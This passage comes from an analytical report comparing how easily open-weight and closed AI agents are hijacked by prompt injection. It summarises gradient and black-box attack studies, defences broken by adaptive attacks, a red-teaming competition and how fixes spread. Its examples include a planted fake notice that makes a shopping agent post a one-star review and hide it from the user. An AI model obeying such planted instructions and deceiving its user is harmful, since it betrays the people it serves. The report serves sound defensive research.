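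They give two reasons for TAP's advantage. The first is that gradients are a poor guide to which tokens will work. When they replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones in two of the four domains, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. The second is that an injection's success depends on its meaning. A language model can write text that looks like an administrator's order, which often fooled Qwen3-4B, or like a routine part of a business document, which worked better on GPT-5. GCG is unlikely to produce such text by swapping tokens.

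The random version of GCG still used the model's probabilities to choose among its candidates, which an attacker who sees only the model's output can't do. So although gradients added nothing in this test, having the weights may still have helped.

TAP's success also depended on the model writing the injections, GPT-5, which is far more capable than the model under attack. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead, the success rate of reusable injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. Tailored injections still succeeded 36.6% of the time, more often than GCG.

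In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) got a similar result with a different black-box method. They trained a small language model to write injections by rewarding it for successful attacks and for attempts that a second model judged more promising than the previous best. The trained model succeeded against Qwen3-4B 42.5% of the time, with at most 260 attempts per task. But they took GCG's results from the same research group's earlier work, so this isn't a second test of gradient-based attacks.

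Both comparisons leave open whether gradients would be more useful against larger models, or with a better method than GCG.

### Breaking defences without gradients

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers' adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

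The attack on Meta-SecAlign was a search that didn't use gradients, so these results are not clearly an argument against publishing weights. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. Against one jailbreak defence, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that learned from the model's responses. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced despite having limited information. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

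Knowing how a defence works can also help attackers, and keeping the model's weights secret doesn't prevent this if the defence's design is public. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions, which would suggest that an injection caused them. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design, and 95% when the attacker did.

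The researchers deliberately allowed attackers a lot of computing power and didn't measure how much effort each attack took, so the study can't provide a value for λ. It does show that success rates against fixed attacks are a poor guide to security. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still mostly test defences against fixed templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers it reviews use automated search, six of them with gradients.

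### Better gradient attacks on larger models

The doubts about gradients were partly doubts about GCG and similar methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed better attacks. The agents, mainly running on Claude, had access to more than 30 existing attack methods and repeatedly wrote and tested new versions. Their best methods, developed on smaller, unrelated models, succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The best older method succeeded 82% of the time after careful tuning. But the attack only had to make the model print a single word, which is much easier than getting an agent to send money to the right account.

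In October, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an improved version of these attacks to make models call tools. One target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI about five times the size of Qwen3-4B. The paper tested the attacks on this model with no added defence, with the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, and with the paper's own new defence, which limits how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. The table compares the results with those of the June study.

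| Target | Attack using gradients | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5 writing the black-box injections (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*) | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5-mini writing them (same study) | 24.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence (Shilov and colleagues) | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Meta-SecAlign's training method (same study) | 100% | 85% |
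| GPT-OSS-20B, new defence (same study) | 90% | 10% |

The last row is the best evidence that holding the weights can matter a great deal, but it exaggerates the difference. The gradient attack searched for a separate text for each of 100 goals, and the researchers counted a success if any text found during the search worked. The rate was 84% when they counted only the attack's final choice. The black-box attacker was a language model that had trained on other goals and then wrote one injection for each of the 100. It might have done much better with a separate search for each goal.

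The choice of gradient method mattered even more. The researchers' initial attack succeeded only 2% of the time against the new defence. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol revise it over 50 rounds, with full access to the weights and the defence, and the improved version succeeded 90% of the time with the same amount of computing. Each attack used about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a single modern AI chip can do in minutes. The June study's result is therefore better evidence about GCG than about gradient attacks in general.

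It is also plausible that gradients would help most against a well-defended model, because they provide information even when every attempt fails. A black-box attacker learns from its successes, so it has little to learn from when nearly every attempt fails. When Shilov and colleagues trained a black-box attacker directly against their new defence, only 3.2% of its attempts worked during training. Chen and colleagues addressed the shortage of successes by having a second model compare failed attempts, which raised their success rate against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks from 25% to 37%.

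Gradient attacks need more computing on larger models, though. For Llama-3.3-70B, Shilov and colleagues allowed 50 times as much computing per attack, which limited them to 20 tasks. The attacks succeeded on 12 tasks without a defence and on seven with the new one. Their black-box attacks on the same model succeeded 99% of the time without the defence and 1% with it, but on a different benchmark, so the results aren't directly comparable. None of these studies tested gradient attacks on an open model near the frontier.

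### Closed models are only partly closed

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. The service reports how far the model's answers are from the ones the customer wants, so customers can see whether the training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use these reports to score injections against Google's Gemini models, and so get some of the information that the weights would have provided.

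They tested 40 existing injections on two models:

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| After a search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| After a search guided by the service's reports | about 65% | 82% |

Trying many variations and keeping the best one accounts for nearly half of the improvement, and the leaked information accounts for the rest. The attacks cost less than $10 in total because fine-tuning was free, but each took between 16 and 60 hours.

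The researchers told Google about the leak in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the service's settings so that customers could no longer match the reported numbers to individual inputs. These models are now old, but any company that offers fine-tuning still has to decide how much to tell customers about the training. Labunets and colleagues argue that whatever helps honest customers can help attackers too.

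Attackers can also practise on an open model and hope that the attack transfers to a closed one. In the June study, GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable, at 7.7% for reusable strings. The researchers prepared the strings on only one model, and strings prepared on several might transfer better. Human-written attacks can also fail to transfer. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

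Injections in ordinary language transferred very well to some closed models. Shilov and colleagues trained attackers on versions of GPT-OSS-20B and tested the resulting injections on other models. The injections never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5, but the best attacker succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. How much protection a closed model gets from private weights therefore depends heavily on the model.

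Against OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna, attackers trained on the open model succeeded at most 8% of the time, while one trained on Luna itself succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. Training on Luna required only the ability to send it many injections, not access to its weights.

Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. The thief would then have everything an open model offers attackers, while honest outside researchers could still use the model only through an account.

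### Practice that nobody sees

Even if gradients were useless, an attacker could run a black-box search on a downloaded model without anyone noticing. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the search needs. Chen and colleagues' method needs at most 260 per task, while RL-Hammer, an older black-box method they compared it with, used 3,900 to train a reusable attacker. The original GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total.

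Suppose the provider of a closed model shut down every account that reached a hypothetical limit of 1,000 suspicious attempts. The first attacker would finish without losing an account. The second would need four accounts, and a search as long as GCG's would need 256. Monitoring would stop crude searches much more effectively than efficient ones, so practicing privately on open weights will become less valuable if attackers keep reducing the number of attempts they need.

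Providers may also find it hard to tell attackers from customers. Many companies send test injections to their own agents, so a provider can't simply ban everyone who sends one. Labunets and colleagues say that Google couldn't have distinguished their fine-tuning jobs from ordinary ones.

A provider that logs attempted attacks can learn from them, as OpenAI does when it uses attacks on its Atlas browser to train the agent. When attackers develop an attack on their own copy of an open model, the publisher doesn't see it until someone uses it on a real agent and the victim reports it. Practicing privately can therefore lengthen *T*, the time an attack keeps working, as well as make attacks easier to find.

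Attackers who practice on their own copy of a model usually still have to guess what task the user will set, which tools the agent has and what instructions the deployer has given it. In the June study, TAP's reusable injections worked almost as well against Qwen3-4B on travel tasks as on the tasks the researchers had used to develop them. Against GPT-5, they never worked on the travel tasks. Attackers may therefore get less from general practice on a strong model, and more from learning about a particular victim.

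### Estimating λ for agents

These experiments measured success rates, while λ is about effort. A rough conversion is possible if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, because it then takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. If attempts cost about the same with and without the weights, λ is roughly the ratio of the two success rates. An attacker with the weights can always use a black-box method instead, so the better of the two rates belongs on top:

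λ ≈ max(*p* with gradients, *p* black-box) / *p* black-box

For Qwen3-4B, the ratio is 1 if GPT-5 writes the black-box injections and about 2.3 if GPT-5-mini does. For GPT-OSS-20B, it is 1 without a defence, 1.2 with Meta-SecAlign's training method and 9 with the new defence. In the Gemini experiment, which compared a search that used leaked information with one that used random numbers, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.5.

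A reasonable range for λ is therefore 1 to about 2 for most of the models in these experiments, and perhaps up to 9 for one that resists injections unusually well. The 9 is probably too high because the comparison favoured the gradient attack. On the other hand, none of the studies behind these estimates measured the value of practising unobserved.

In the earlier illustration of Anderson's theory, where λ was 4, attackers needed 1,000 hours per injection against the open backend and 4,000 against the closed one that its developer had tested with full access. If λ is 1.5, attackers would need 1,500 hours against the closed backend, a small advantage compared with the seventeenfold difference in success rates between models in the public competition. If λ is 9, they would need 9,000 hours, and keeping the weights private could matter about as much as how well the developer trained the model.

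λ could rise as open models catch up with the best closed ones. If they also become harder to hijack, black-box attackers will have fewer successes to learn from and gradients will be worth more. AI is already making gradient attacks better, as the improvement from 2% to 90% shows.

Better language models will also help attackers who don't have the weights, which would push λ back towards 1. In the June study, reusable injections written by GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini were four times as successful against Qwen3-4B and almost twelve times as successful against GPT-5.

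Closed models could also lose some of their protection even if their developers stay just as secretive. Attacks transferred fairly well between Qwen models of very different sizes, and the researchers think differences in design and training are the main barrier to transfer between model families. They leave open whether that barrier will last as open models approach the frontier. If it doesn't, an attacker could privately develop an injection on a downloaded model, with access to its gradients, and then use it against an agent that runs on a closed one.

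## Whether public scrutiny has made open models harder to hijack

If public testing works as its supporters expect, open models should by now resist injections well, or at least be catching up with closed ones. Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison, a three-week competition in which 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

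### Thirteen models under attack

Participants could write only the planted text. The agent used tools such as email or a shopping service in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A fake policy notice, hidden in another customer's review, instructed the assistant to post one star instead and tell the user that the five-star review had gone up. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and kept it from the user.

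The website gave the models different made-up names for each participant, so nobody could single out a particular company's model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to hijack, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. The rates for two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking was 4.8%, and the highest rate, 8.5%, was for a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

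The organisers kept a sample of the successful attacks for later tests, up to nine for each model in each scenario. The size of each model's sample gives a rough ranking of all 13:

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 150 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 163 |
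| Grok 4 | Closed | 182 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 211 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Open | 217 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 253 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 272 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 276 |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 344 |

Kimi K2, Meta-SecAlign and DeepSeek can't process images, so they were not tested on the eight computer-use scenarios, and their numbers are too low relative to those of the other models. GPT-5.1 was added late, which also lowers its number.

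The six most resistant models are all closed, but so are the two least resistant. The four open models fall in between, in the weaker half of the table. A company that picked a closed model without checking the results could therefore have chosen one less resistant than any of the open models. Surprisingly, Meta-SecAlign did only about as well as Kimi K2, even though its makers trained it specifically to resist injections.

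The organisers asked vendors to switch off extra filters, so these results describe the models alone, not the full product a paying customer gets. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. But the model names were hidden, so participants are unlikely to have gone easy on Anthropic's models.

The competition also provides some evidence about Raymond's "eyeballs". The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The organisers identified five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. A few unusually skilled testers produced most of the useful results. Inviting a large crowd may be a good way to find such people, but prize money can attract them to closed models too.

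### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on every model that could process them. How well an attack worked elsewhere depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
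| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus, the strongest model, usually worked on the others too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. This is partly expected, because an attack that beats Opus has already passed a harder test. The sample is also small, with only 44 attacks that beat Opus. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the most portable attacks may exploit weaknesses in following instructions that many models share.

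The previous section raised the worry that attackers could develop an injection privately on a downloaded model and then use it against a closed one. In this test, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. The reverse route looks more dangerous, because an attack that someone developed on Opus with an ordinary account would probably work on agents running on open models. Users of weaker backends, open or closed, are therefore exposed to attacks found on the strongest ones. But the participants wrote their attacks by hand, without using any model's weights, so the table doesn't show how well gradient attacks would transfer.

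### What 0.5% means after a hundred attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

By this calculation, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and a 99% chance against Kimi K2 Thinking. An even chance would take about 138 attempts against Opus and 14 against Kimi. The difference matters most if every attempt risks detection.

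Real attempts aren't independent, however. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios seem to have been fairly easy and others very hard. A victim's risk therefore depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do, which an average rate doesn't show.

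Attackers also learn from their attempts. For several models, successes came faster after someone found an effective approach and reused it. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So once an attacker has found a working email, the chance that the next copy succeeds is closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

CAISI recommends counting repeated attempts for this reason. *LoginTrap* (2026) tested web-browsing agents by planting fake login prompts. Success rates varied between models, but with enough tries the attack worked on every page tested. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that the risk also grows as agents act more often, since each new email or web page they read gives an attacker another opportunity.

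### Benchmarks that mix openness with size and age

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues compared many more models, 34 in all. They collected 194,331 attacks from volunteers and used them to build a benchmark. They froze agents at the moment an attack reached the model, so that differences in the surrounding program wouldn't affect the comparison. Models that reasoned more before answering were more secure, but larger models were no more secure than smaller ones.

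*INFUSE*, which tests agents on long command-line tasks, found attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models. No model openly refused injected instructions more than 1% of the time. Models that took more steps to do ordinary work tended to be hijacked more often, perhaps because they read more planted text. A model that gives up early could therefore look secure even if it is bad at recognising attacks.

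Comparing open and closed models using figures like these is often unfair. The open models in *INFUSE* had at most 32 billion weights, while the closed ones included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections hidden in technical documents, has the same problem. Attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three open models with seven or eight billion weights, 56% of the time on the closed GPT-4o, and 11% of the time on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. The 45-percentage-point gap between the two closed models is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and any of the open ones.

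Small open models are popular with researchers because they are cheap to run. A lot of public scrutiny therefore goes to models that few companies would choose for an important agent today, and the developer of a large open model may not learn much from attacks on them.

*I-HITL* (2026) compared ten models on three attacks: removing a spending limit, stealing login details and taking over an account. Open models from Qwen and DeepSeek were significantly more vulnerable than the closed ones. The first two attacks also often worked on the less advanced GPT and Gemini models, while no attack worked on Claude. Some of the open models attempted the account takeover but weren't capable enough to finish it, and the researchers counted those runs as failed attacks. If such models become more capable without getting better at recognizing attacks, their measured security will get worse.

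Results from the *LivePI* benchmark are better for open models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists these success rates from May:

| Model | Weights | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 29.6% |

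So an open model can be harder to hijack than closed models from OpenAI and Google, at least on one benchmark.

The newest of these comparisons tests how many different kinds of attack work on a model. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) builds an automated attacker that writes injections for each of 34 techniques, such as faking an earlier part of the conversation, and revises the ones that fail. Against the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the techniques worked at least once in the AgentDojo benchmark. The closed Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant model tested. If Qwen's developer blocked one technique, attackers would still have many others, so *r*, the number of usable attacks found per year, might barely fall.

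### Government hijacking tests

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Agents running on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the leading US models CAISI tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

In CAISI's openly political announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also grouped models by country, not by whether they had open weights. DeepSeek's models have open weights, but so does OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was among the American models. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, but weaker evidence about open models in general.

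A test from July 2026 is more encouraging. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put models in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model in one set of cases, then used the most successful on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese company.

CAISI then used an automated attacker that tailored its injections to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the injection. The closed models also had their developers' filters switched on, while the open models had no added filters, because a company running them itself would get them that way. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the filters.

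GLM-5.2 is the best example so far in support of the view that public scrutiny helps. Any developer can train against an attack once it is public, and GLM-5.2 resists all 31 attacks, as supporters of open weights would hope. However, it isn't known whether Z.ai trained on those attacks. Resistance to known attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to new ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed. Google DeepMind later tested GLM-5.3, the next version, with adaptive attackers and found that it had very little resistance.

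Governments haven't tested every important open model for hijacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined misuse, measuring how well Kimi K3 could attack other systems. A company that wants to run an agent on Kimi K3 can't use the assessment to judge how easily a stranger's email could hijack the agent.

### Why the best closed models are ahead

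A model responds to an email the same way whether or not its weights are public, so openness can affect the attack success rate only through what attackers learn from the weights and what developers and testers do after the release. In the public competition, participants attacked all 13 models through the same website without knowing which was which, so having downloaded Qwen's weights would have helped them little. The gap between Qwen and Claude must therefore come almost entirely from how their developers built and trained them.

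One possible reason is that open models are a few months behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American open model trailed by six. Earlier estimates of the gap were larger. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the American lead over China at roughly eight months.

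Lower general ability explains little of the difference in security. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were hijacked slightly less often, but ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, and with so few models even that could be chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on the science test, yet Gemini, the closed model, was hijacked almost twice as often. *INFUSE* found a similarly weak relationship.

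Security training may improve with time even if general ability matters little. Of the 2,679 attacks that the organisers ran again, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because 344 of those attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all 344 worked on it again, its rate on the remaining attacks would be about 37%, and the newer model's could be no higher than 18%, so the success rate at least halved in one generation.

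A lag of that size could account for a twofold gap between open and closed models, but some gaps are much larger. In the same test, 30% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, although both models came out in the same month. GPT-5 was three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking but still did better in the competition.

The developer's effort is a more convincing explanation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models with jailbreaks spread over several messages. Success rates ranged from 26% against a very small Google model to 93% against Mistral Large 2. Openness can't explain that range, since anyone can download all eight. Cisco attributed the differences partly to developers' priorities and noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security in their technical reports. Cisco tested resistance to jailbreaks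 rather than injections, but a company that neglects one may well neglect the other.

Openness might still indirectly affect how much effort a company puts into security, since a company that charges for its model has more money for security staff and more customers to lose. But Amazon's two closed models show that charging for access doesn't guarantee good results.

The cleanest test would compare an open and a closed model that the same developer trained in the same way. OpenAI and Google both publish some models and keep others closed, but the ones they publish are usually weaker. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved 63% of the tasks on a test of fixing real software bugs, while the open gpt-oss solved 43%. The October experiments by Shilov and colleagues came closest to such a comparison for hijacking. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna resisted hijacking much better than its open GPT-OSS-20B, but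 Luna is much newer, so the difference could easily reflect a year of progress in training.

A developer could resolve much of this question by publishing the weights of a model that it had previously sold only as a service. The two versions would be equally resistant on the day of release, and researchers could then track how quickly people found new attacks on each.

### Where a report about a model goes

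Someone who discovers an email that reliably hijacks agents on a closed model can simply tell the developer. With an open model, telling the publisher isn't enough, because hosting companies, companies that run their own copies and the makers of derivatives each have to act too.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may not know which model it is built on. Until an outsider identified the base model of Cursor's Composer 2, anyone who found a flaw in Composer 2 would have had no reason to tell Moonshot AI, which developed the base model, or others who used that model.

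*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a better system for reporting flaws in AI systems: a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and a way to pass each report to all the developers it might concern. The last matters most for open models, because so many separate organisations may need to act.

Some pieces of such a system exist. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on a version of Kimi K2 that an automated scanner tested with injections meant to make it express hatred of humans. The model passed 98 of 256 tests. The entry names the developer, Moonshot AI, and the company that hosted the tested copy, Together AI, either of which could do something about the problem. But a database entry doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a company running its own copy of Kimi K2 would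 have to look the entry up.

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, keeps a catalogue based on published research. One entry describes instructions hidden in images of documents and lists three closed models and three open ones as affected. The paper behind it came out on September 3, 2026, and Promptfoo added the entry six days later. Deployers can use a catalogue like this to learn quickly that their model has a problem, but attackers have had the same information for at least as long because the research was already public.

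A large and varied collection of working attacks is more useful to a developer than a single report, because the developer can use the attacks as training examples.

### Who gets the attacks

The public competition produced such a collection, and the organisers shared it in a way that favoured closed developers. The participating AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The organisers name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among their collaborators, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which made three of the four open models.

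The organisers publicly released 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that they chose attacks that hadn't worked on any closed model, so publishing them wouldn't compromise proprietary systems. Alibaba could use the attacks to train its next model, but attackers could immediately use them against companies running agents on Qwen.

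The organisers had good reason not to publish the attacks that beat Opus, because doing so would have exposed almost every model, and they let other researchers request evaluations on the full set. Still, the outcome was close to the opposite of what the optimistic case predicts. Volunteers spent weeks finding flaws in open models, and several closed developers were better able to learn from those flaws than the open models' own developers.

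Closed developers also do a lot of testing in private. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards the automated attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new kinds of manipulation, not just new wordings. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, settled on a narrow group of strategies when it trained against a single model. Anthropic found that teaching early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to obey instructions hidden in text a user had pasted in. Outsiders can read about these lessons, but they don't get the attacks or the training data.

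Private testing can also miss weaknesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker used nothing but fake conversation turns. The general attack did not reveal how well this one technique worked. Outside testers with different habits might have noticed sooner, as Raymond would have expected.

Providers of closed models also see real attacks on their customers, as OpenAI does with Atlas. Open developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can study attacks on the versions they host themselves, but they don't see attacks on copies run by other companies, such as Airbnb.

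Developers also have public tools for testing whether their models can be hijacked. Damianakis and Psounis released their automated attacker together with the attacks it generated, and each attempt takes less than a second on one AI chip. Any developer could run it before publishing a model, but few outsiders would know whether one had. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, for example, it reported results for coding and mathematics but, according to CAISI, none for hijacking.

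Repeated competitions could show whether open models are catching up. Gray Swan, the company that hosted this one, ran an earlier contest in 2025 with success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%. Those rates are close to the range in this competition, but the models and tasks were different. The organisers plan a new round every quarter with the latest models and new scenarios. If open developers are learning from public attacks, their models should move up the ranking over several rounds, including on unpublished attacks.

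## How long fixes take to reach running agents

When a developer learns from an attack and trains a more resistant model, agents still running the old one are no safer. Software has the same delay between writing a fix and installing it, and researchers have measured that delay in detail, including for programs that many companies copy and modify.

### Fixes that attackers can read

Open-source projects usually add fixes to a public code repository first, and most users receive them in the next release, which may be weeks away. In the meantime, anyone can read the fix, work out what was wrong with the old code and attack people who still run it.

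Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, measured this head start for more than 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 70% of the fixes were in the repository before anyone announced the flaw, and more than half were there over a week before. Developers had fixed 88% of the highly severe flaws by the time of the announcement, compared with 59% of the mild ones. Fixing severe flaws before announcing them is good practice, but someone who watches repositories can often learn about the most dangerous flaws before the announcement, sometimes months before.

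Few changes to a repository have anything to do with security. Firefox received about 39 changes a day, and only about one every three days fixed a security flaw. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) showed how attackers watching the repository could narrow the search. At first this was easy, because the description of a change often gave the number of a bug report, and if Mozilla had restricted access to that report, the change was almost certainly a security fix.

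Mozilla then began to disguise the descriptions, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on what was still visible, such as a change's author, its size and the type of file. An attacker who checked the classifier's top two suggestions every day would have added 148 days of exposure over a 229-day period, several times the exposure caused by users installing updates slowly. Even checking two random changes a day would have added more than two months. Barth and colleagues concluded that projects should keep security fixes in a private copy of the code, visible only to trusted testers, until the update is ready for everyone.

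When a developer publishes a more resistant version of a model, attackers can work out which injections it fixed, even though they can't read the fix in the weights as they could in source code. They can download both versions, run the same injections against each and keep those that work only on the old version. They can then target any deployer who hasn't updated. The developer could reduce this risk by giving hosting companies and large deployers the new weights early, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

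Li and Paxson estimated from a hand check of 50 cases that about 7% of security fixes left part of the flaw open and about 5% broke something else. Developers typically took another six months to finish an incomplete fix and about a month to repair a harmful one. Both percentages are probably too low, because the researchers could find a follow-up fix only if it mentioned the original.

Those fixes changed a median of seven lines of code. Training changes a model much less predictably. Anthropic found, for example, that teaching a model to distrust tool results made it easier to fool with pasted text. So a deployer may be sensible to test a new model for a few weeks before installing it, even though this leaves the agent exposed for longer.

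### Copied and forked code

Programs that share code are the closest software precedent for derivatives of a model. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied how 8.4 million Windows computers received patches for ten popular programs over five years. They found 80 flaws in code that two of the programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118. In one case, patching began six days later for Adobe's document reader than for its Flash player. Attackers could use what they learned from the first patch against the second program. Many users also patched one program and not the other.

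Fixes pass through a longer chain to reach Android phones. Linux developers write a fix for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google adds it to Android's version of the kernel, a chip maker such as Qualcomm adapts that version to its chips, and the phone maker adapts it again. *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced fixes through this chain to more than 20 phone models. Nearly half of the flaws were still unpatched on phones about 200 days after the first public fix, and 10% to 30% stayed unpatched for a year or more. Phones didn't get fixes for the more severe flaws any sooner.

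One of these flaws let attackers take complete control of a phone. Linux developers fixed it on February 1, 2018. Google copied the fix into its Android code five days later, apparently without realising how serious the flaw was, and didn't announce it in its security bulletin until October 2019. Samsung's Galaxy S8 got the fix by accident when it moved to a newer version of Android, which used different Qualcomm code. Qualcomm never added the fix to the older version's code, so phones with the same chip that stayed on that version remained vulnerable unless their makers found the fix elsewhere.

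Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons for the delays. Companies further down the chain often didn't know which changes fixed security flaws, and their own modifications could conflict with the changes they received. An open-weight model can pass through a similar chain:

| Step | Android | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux developers fix the kernel | The developer publishes more resistant weights |
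| 2 | Google adds the fix to Android's kernel | The maker of a derivative repeats its fine-tuning on the new weights |
| 3 | A chip maker adapts the kernel to its chips | Someone compresses the result to run on cheaper hardware |
| 4 | The phone maker sends out an update | The deployer tests the new model and installs it |

Both causes of delay are probably worse for models. A company that modifies Android can copy one small fix and leave the rest of its code alone, but a developer publishes new weights as a complete model. Companies further down the chain may also be unable to tell that a new version is more secure, since developers such as Z.ai don't always publish results on hijacking.

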